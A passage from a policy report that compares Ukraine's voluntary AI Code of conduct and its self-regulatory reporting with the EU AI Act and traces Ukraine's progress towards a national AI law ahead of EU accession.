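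Supporters can also defend the low first threshold on the grounds that strict demands might have kept most companies away, since they join voluntarily and can leave the SRO with six months' notice. The first reporting period lasted only about half a year, and several signatories had little reason to keep such records before. A low threshold also suits a preparatory stage, although Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026) write in *Regulation of artificial intelligence* that participants undertake to introduce risk management systems, which is far more than the one-example test requires.

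This defence is convincing for a first year, but it weakens each year the threshold stays the same. The threshold would also matter more if the Code became the basis for certification schemes, a possibility mentioned in the OECD's policy database. A certificate that a company could earn with one example and a list of document titles would mislead customers who relied on it.

CEDEM's place in the secretariat is the best safeguard against companies protecting each other. As a civil society organisation, CEDEM reads the reports and can help issue warnings or force a vote that the members would rather avoid. But it has no vote and shares the secretariat with a trade association. It also helped initiate the Code, so it has some interest in presenting the project as a success.

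The lack of information is probably a bigger problem than the judges' bias. Even a fully independent secretariat could not act on a breach if the template has no field for it and users have no formal way to report it. The companies could fix much of this without a new law by adding fields for problems and breaches to the template, opening a complaints channel, and publishing a yearly summary of how many signatories reported and what the secretariat recommended.

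## How the Code prepares for a law modelled on the EU AI Act

The companies could fix their own reporting system, but they could not give anyone the power to take a harmful product off the market or fine its maker. A law modelled on the EU AI Act would create both powers. The Code covers many of the same subjects as the Act, so a signatory that took the Code seriously would already have some useful habits. The signatory would still lack most of the records that the Act requires for high-risk systems.

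Some Ukrainian companies need to know the EU AI Act and its timetable whatever Ukraine's parliament does, because the Act applies to firms outside the EU that sell AI systems there or whose systems produce results for use there. European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026) put Ukraine's AI market at nearly $420 million in 2025, with more than 240 companies, and reported that a significant share of the sector exports or plans to.

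### What the Act requires

Duties under the Act depend mainly on what a system is for. Article 5 bans a short list of uses, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and inferring people's emotions at work or school. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, among them education, employment, essential services and policing. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, is also high-risk.

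The provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) has the heaviest duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and register most Annex III systems in an EU database. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) has lighter duties, such as assigning competent people to supervise it.

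Article 50 adds transparency duties that also apply to systems outside the high-risk group. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. Many everyday systems are subject to few other duties. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which the Code barely covers.

Fines under the EU AI Act reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The limit is whichever amount is higher for large companies, and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A small Ukrainian exporter with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000 for neglecting its duties on high-risk AI systems.

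The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Most other provisions followed on 2 August 2026, as *New EU rules on AI content transparency enter into force* explains. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, as Ekonomichna Pravda's *Щось пішло не так* (2026) reported. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Signatories that sell high-risk systems in the EU thus have sixteen more months to prepare for the Annex III duties.

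### Which habits carry over

The table compares the Act with the Code on seven points.

| Subject | EU AI Act | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A continuous process for each high-risk system | A general duty to control risks, by methods the company chooses |
| Data quality | Relevant and sufficiently representative data for high-risk systems, with checks for bias | Representative training data for all systems; audits optional |
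| Human oversight | Competent people who can override or stop a high-risk system | Human review, and a right to challenge significant decisions |
| Disclosure | Notices about chatbots, disclosure of deepfakes, machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Explanation of abilities, limits and data sources; chatbot notices and labels optional |
| Banned practices | A binding list | Examples in an optional list |
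| Outside assessment | Compulsory for some biometric systems and many regulated products; self-assessment for most Annex III uses | None required |
| Penalties | Fines, and orders to withdraw a system | Warnings, then loss of signatory status |

A company could bring habits from the Code to the Act, such as testing before release, auditing datasets, appointing someone to oversee a system and telling users about a chatbot. The Act makes several of these stricter. For instance, a provider must test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds that it set in advance, while the Code has no thresholds. The Act lets the provider choose the thresholds, but a provider that chose lax ones would have to defend them to an authority.

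The Code prepares companies least for the EU AI Act's rules on record-keeping and reporting. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to keep its technical documentation for ten years and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. The Code has no equivalent. The SRO's report template covers document titles and review dates, so a company could fill it in for several years and still be unable to show an inspector how it tested a particular system.

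The Code also leaves a gap in classification. A company first has to work out whether Annex III covers its product, and the Code's reference to the OECD framework does not help it do so. The answer would differ widely among the signatories. A writing assistant or an app for finding gaming partners would probably fall outside Annex III and face mainly the transparency duties. An AI tool that a tutoring platform used to grade students might be covered.

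The Code and the EU AI Act differ less on outside assessment than they seem to. *Міжнародні підходи до розвитку ШІ та принципів відповідальності за використання*, by the CEDEM lawyers Petriv and Spesyvtseva (2025), lists compulsory certification for certain systems among the Act's main features. But for most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and an outside body takes part mainly for biometric systems. Where providers assess themselves, the Act lets an authority demand the documents behind the assessment, but the SRO's secretariat has no comparable power under the Code.

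The Code goes further than the Act in a few ways. Its duty to disclose the sources of training data covers every system, while the Act requires a public summary of training content only from providers of general-purpose models. Any company can use the Code's suggested human rights assessment, whereas the Act requires one mainly from public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The Code also discourages real-time facial recognition in general, while the Act bans its use by police in public places, with exceptions.

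The Code's right to challenge a decision is closer to the rights in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, than to those in the AI Act. The GDPR restricts decisions made by machines alone and lets people contest them. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions involving high-risk systems. Ukraine would need both laws to give its citizens the same protection, and it has only partly adopted the GDPR's rules. The Verkhovna Rada Research Service's *Parliamentary Study on the Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) treats this as a central difficulty in bringing the AI Act into Ukrainian law. The data protection reform, bill 8153, has passed only its first reading.

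The Act is also clearer than the Code about products with both military and civilian uses. Both exclude defence and national security. But Petriv and Spesyvtseva explain that a military system comes under the Act once someone also uses it for civilian purposes, and that whoever does so must make sure it complies. For example, drone software used by both the army and farmers would have to meet the Act's requirements for its farming use.

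### Would the driver-suspension system be high-risk?

The hypothetical ride-hailing company's system would almost certainly be high-risk under the EU AI Act. Point 4 of Annex III covers AI used to make decisions about the terms or termination of work-related relationships and to monitor people's performance and behaviour in them. The drivers do not have to be employees, because the Act's preamble includes people who provide services through platforms.

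The company could try to claim two exemptions. Annex III exempts the detection of financial fraud, but only from its rule on credit scoring, so this would not help with drivers. Article 6 also exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. Judging from a driver's trips whether that driver is dishonest or dangerous is profiling, so this exemption would not apply either.

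If the company built the system for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer. The diligent company in the earlier comparison would already have done much of the practical work, but it would still have to produce the technical documentation, keep logs, set up a quality management system, complete and sign its own conformity assessment, and register the system. The company that did as little as possible would have to start almost from the beginning.

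The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend a platform worker's account. Automatic suspension would therefore be unlawful in the EU even if a company complied fully with the AI Act. A signatory that prepared only for the AI Act could miss this requirement.

None of these rules would protect drivers who work only in Ukraine until Ukraine adopted its own versions.

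### Room for a voluntary code under the Act

Voluntary codes still have a role under the EU AI Act. Article 95 tells the EU's AI Office and the member states to encourage them, mainly so that companies will apply some of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. Companies or their associations can write such codes and involve civil society, which is roughly how the Ukrainian Code came about.

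Article 95 also provides for codes on wider aims such as AI literacy, inclusive design and the protection of vulnerable people. These codes should have clear objectives and indicators to measure progress. The Code has no indicators, and one example a year is a poor substitute. With indicators, the SRO could plausibly continue as a body for lower-risk products, where a regulator would have little to enforce, but it could not replace the regulator for high-risk products.

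Nothing so far shows that Ukraine plans to give the Code this role. The Verkhovna Rada's *План законопроектної роботи Верховної Ради України на 2026 рік* (2026), parliament's legislative plan for the year, describes an AI bill that would classify systems by risk, set requirements for high-risk ones, and define the duties of providers and users. The one-sentence entry does not mention codes of conduct or self-regulation. Judicial and Legal Newspaper wrote that the companies' organisation fits European practice, in which industry standards operate alongside state control, but this comment describes Europe and does not commit the Ukrainian government to the same approach.

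### Progress towards a Ukrainian law

In 2025, Ukraine signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which was meant to be its first binding international step on AI. The convention comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Parties must ensure accountability, through courts, regulators or other means, for harm that AI does to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention binds only states that ratify it, but Petriv and Spesyvtseva treat Ukraine's signature as a reason to start legislating.

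The convention comes with HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing a system's effects that private companies can also use. The Ministry has run workshops on it, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*. HUDERIA offers signatories more guidance on carrying out the Code's human rights assessment than the Code does.

EU accession creates the stronger pressure. Sud.ua's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the European Commission gave Ukraine its conditions for every group of negotiating chapters, and that they include bringing its AI rules into line with EU law. Taras Kachka, the deputy prime minister for European integration, told parliament's digital committee on 30 June that one condition concerns legislation in several digital fields, including AI, according to the committee's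 transcript, *Стенограма* (2026). Another requires Ukraine to show that its administration can enforce that legislation. A private organisation that reads voluntary reports cannot meet either condition.

Official documents give several dates for the law, partly because they refer to different steps.

| Source | Step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Government action plan on AI, approved in May 2025 | The Ministry submits a bill to the Cabinet | Last quarter of 2026 |
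| Parliament's legislative plan, February 2026 | Parliament receives the bill | December 2026 |
| Programme for adapting Ukrainian law to EU law, April 2026 | Target for the AI law | December 2028, or sooner |
| The Ministry's statement, June 2026 | A working group develops the law | During 2026 |

Parliament's plan also schedules debate on the bill for the last quarter of 2026. Since the bill is not due until December, that would leave at most a few weeks to debate it, which is hardly realistic for a law of this size.

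The working group has more than 100 members, including MPs, officials, civil society organisations and foreign experts. At its first meeting in June, it discussed the bill's concept and structure and preparations for a regulator. Sud.ua reported that the meeting took place at the parliamentary committee, while dev.ua reported that it was at the Ministry. An official at the committee's June meeting confirmed that the group works under the committee, although under the plans the Ministry is responsible for the bill.

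The committee's *План роботи* (2026), the work plan it approved on 6 August, lists 28 bills it leads on, and none is about AI. The closest item is a September hearing on bringing digital law into line with the EU's. The lack of an AI bill in the plan is weak evidence of delay, because all 28 bills already had registration numbers and an AI bill due in December could not have had one. Brief searches have found no official AI bill registered since then.

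The government also has not settled who will enforce the law. Officials want to turn the commission that now oversees telecommunications and post into a single digital regulator. The official at the June meeting said that AI could become part of its work if the committee and the government agreed. The EU does not require a single regulator, and Kachka argued that one sufficiently independent body could do several jobs. The official also said that Ukraine could pass a law earlier, but that the target was as late as 2028 because the country had to create the institution and hire and train staff.

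### When to legislate, and how closely to follow the EU

The Ministry regards the voluntary stage as nearly finished, and in June it declared Ukraine "ready for clear legislative rules". In September its chief AI officer, Roman Kyslyi, said "first, we help companies adapt to the EU AI Act", with legislation to follow. The two statements are compatible if the Ministry drafts the law now and parliament adopts it later, but a company would infer quite different deadlines from them.

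Kyslyi was speaking at a meeting with the IT Ukraine Association, which helps to run the SRO's secretariat. The association's *Development of the AI Ecosystem and Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes talks on how companies can adapt and how the association's AI committee could contribute to new rules, but it does not mention the Code or the SRO. The industry seems to have a more direct way to influence the law than through either of them.

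The EU's experience supports the White Paper's case for preparing companies first. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. If Ukraine had copied the original dates, its companies would have faced those duties before EU companies did. But the argument depends on companies using the time to prepare, and the first round of SRO reports has produced no public evidence that they are.

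Petriv and Spesyvtseva took a different view in 2025. They welcomed recommendations and the companies' voluntary commitments as guidance, but wrote that the state's first task was to develop binding rules, particularly on who is liable for an AI system's decisions. They wanted the law to separate the duties of developers, suppliers, users and the state. They also recommended combining voluntary standards with targeted laws, so they were not rejecting the Code. Their view carries some weight because CEDEM helped initiate the Code and sits in the SRO's secretariat.

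A Ukrainian law copied from the EU AI Act would set out what each company must do and which authority can fine it, but not who compensates a person harmed by an AI system. A driver who lost a month's income to a false fraud alert would still need other legislation to recover the money. Ukraine could pass rules on compensation without waiting for the whole AI law.

Parliament's researchers also found that self-regulation cannot fully replace legislation, because it binds only the organisations that adopt it. Their study was about the internal AI policies of courts, universities and other institutions, but the same reasoning applies to the Code, which has seventeen signatories.

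Some MPs worry more about the content of the EU rules than about the delay. At the June meeting, Kira Rudyk argued that the Act regulates too much and makes it harder for Europe to compete with the United States and China. She wanted a Ukrainian version without those limits. Viktoriia Podhorna feared that a law adopted in 2028 would already be out of date, and suggested going further than the Act, possibly with funds for people who lose their jobs to AI.

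The war strengthens the case against strict rules. In 24 Kanal's interview *Від цього залежить наше майбутнє* (2026), Kyslyi argued that Ukraine cannot risk being cautious in developing AI. The AI Act does not cover weapons and other purely military systems, so the objection has little force there. It is more serious for companies that sell to both soldiers and civilians, and for a wartime budget that would have to pay for a new regulator.

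Kachka accepted that light regulation had contributed to Ukraine's digital success, but told Rudyk that EU accession required the fullest possible compliance. He did not expect the EU's current deregulation to help much, because he thought it would probably replace one set of rules with another. He gave Podhorna a more flexible answer, saying that Ukraine could have its own model as long as it fitted the EU's "socket". By this he meant that the model should respect the principles behind the Act, such as fundamental rights and fair competition.

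That flexibility would last only until accession, when the AI Act, as an EU regulation, would apply directly in Ukraine. Kachka's more realistic forecast was that Ukraine could finish negotiations in 2028 and join in 2030. On that timetable, a law adopted in December 2028 would come just in time for the negotiations and govern companies for about two years before the Act replaced it. A distinctive Ukrainian model seems hardly worth the effort for so short a period. Work on the regulator is more worthwhile, because Ukraine would need it both to meet the accession conditions and to enforce the Act afterwards.
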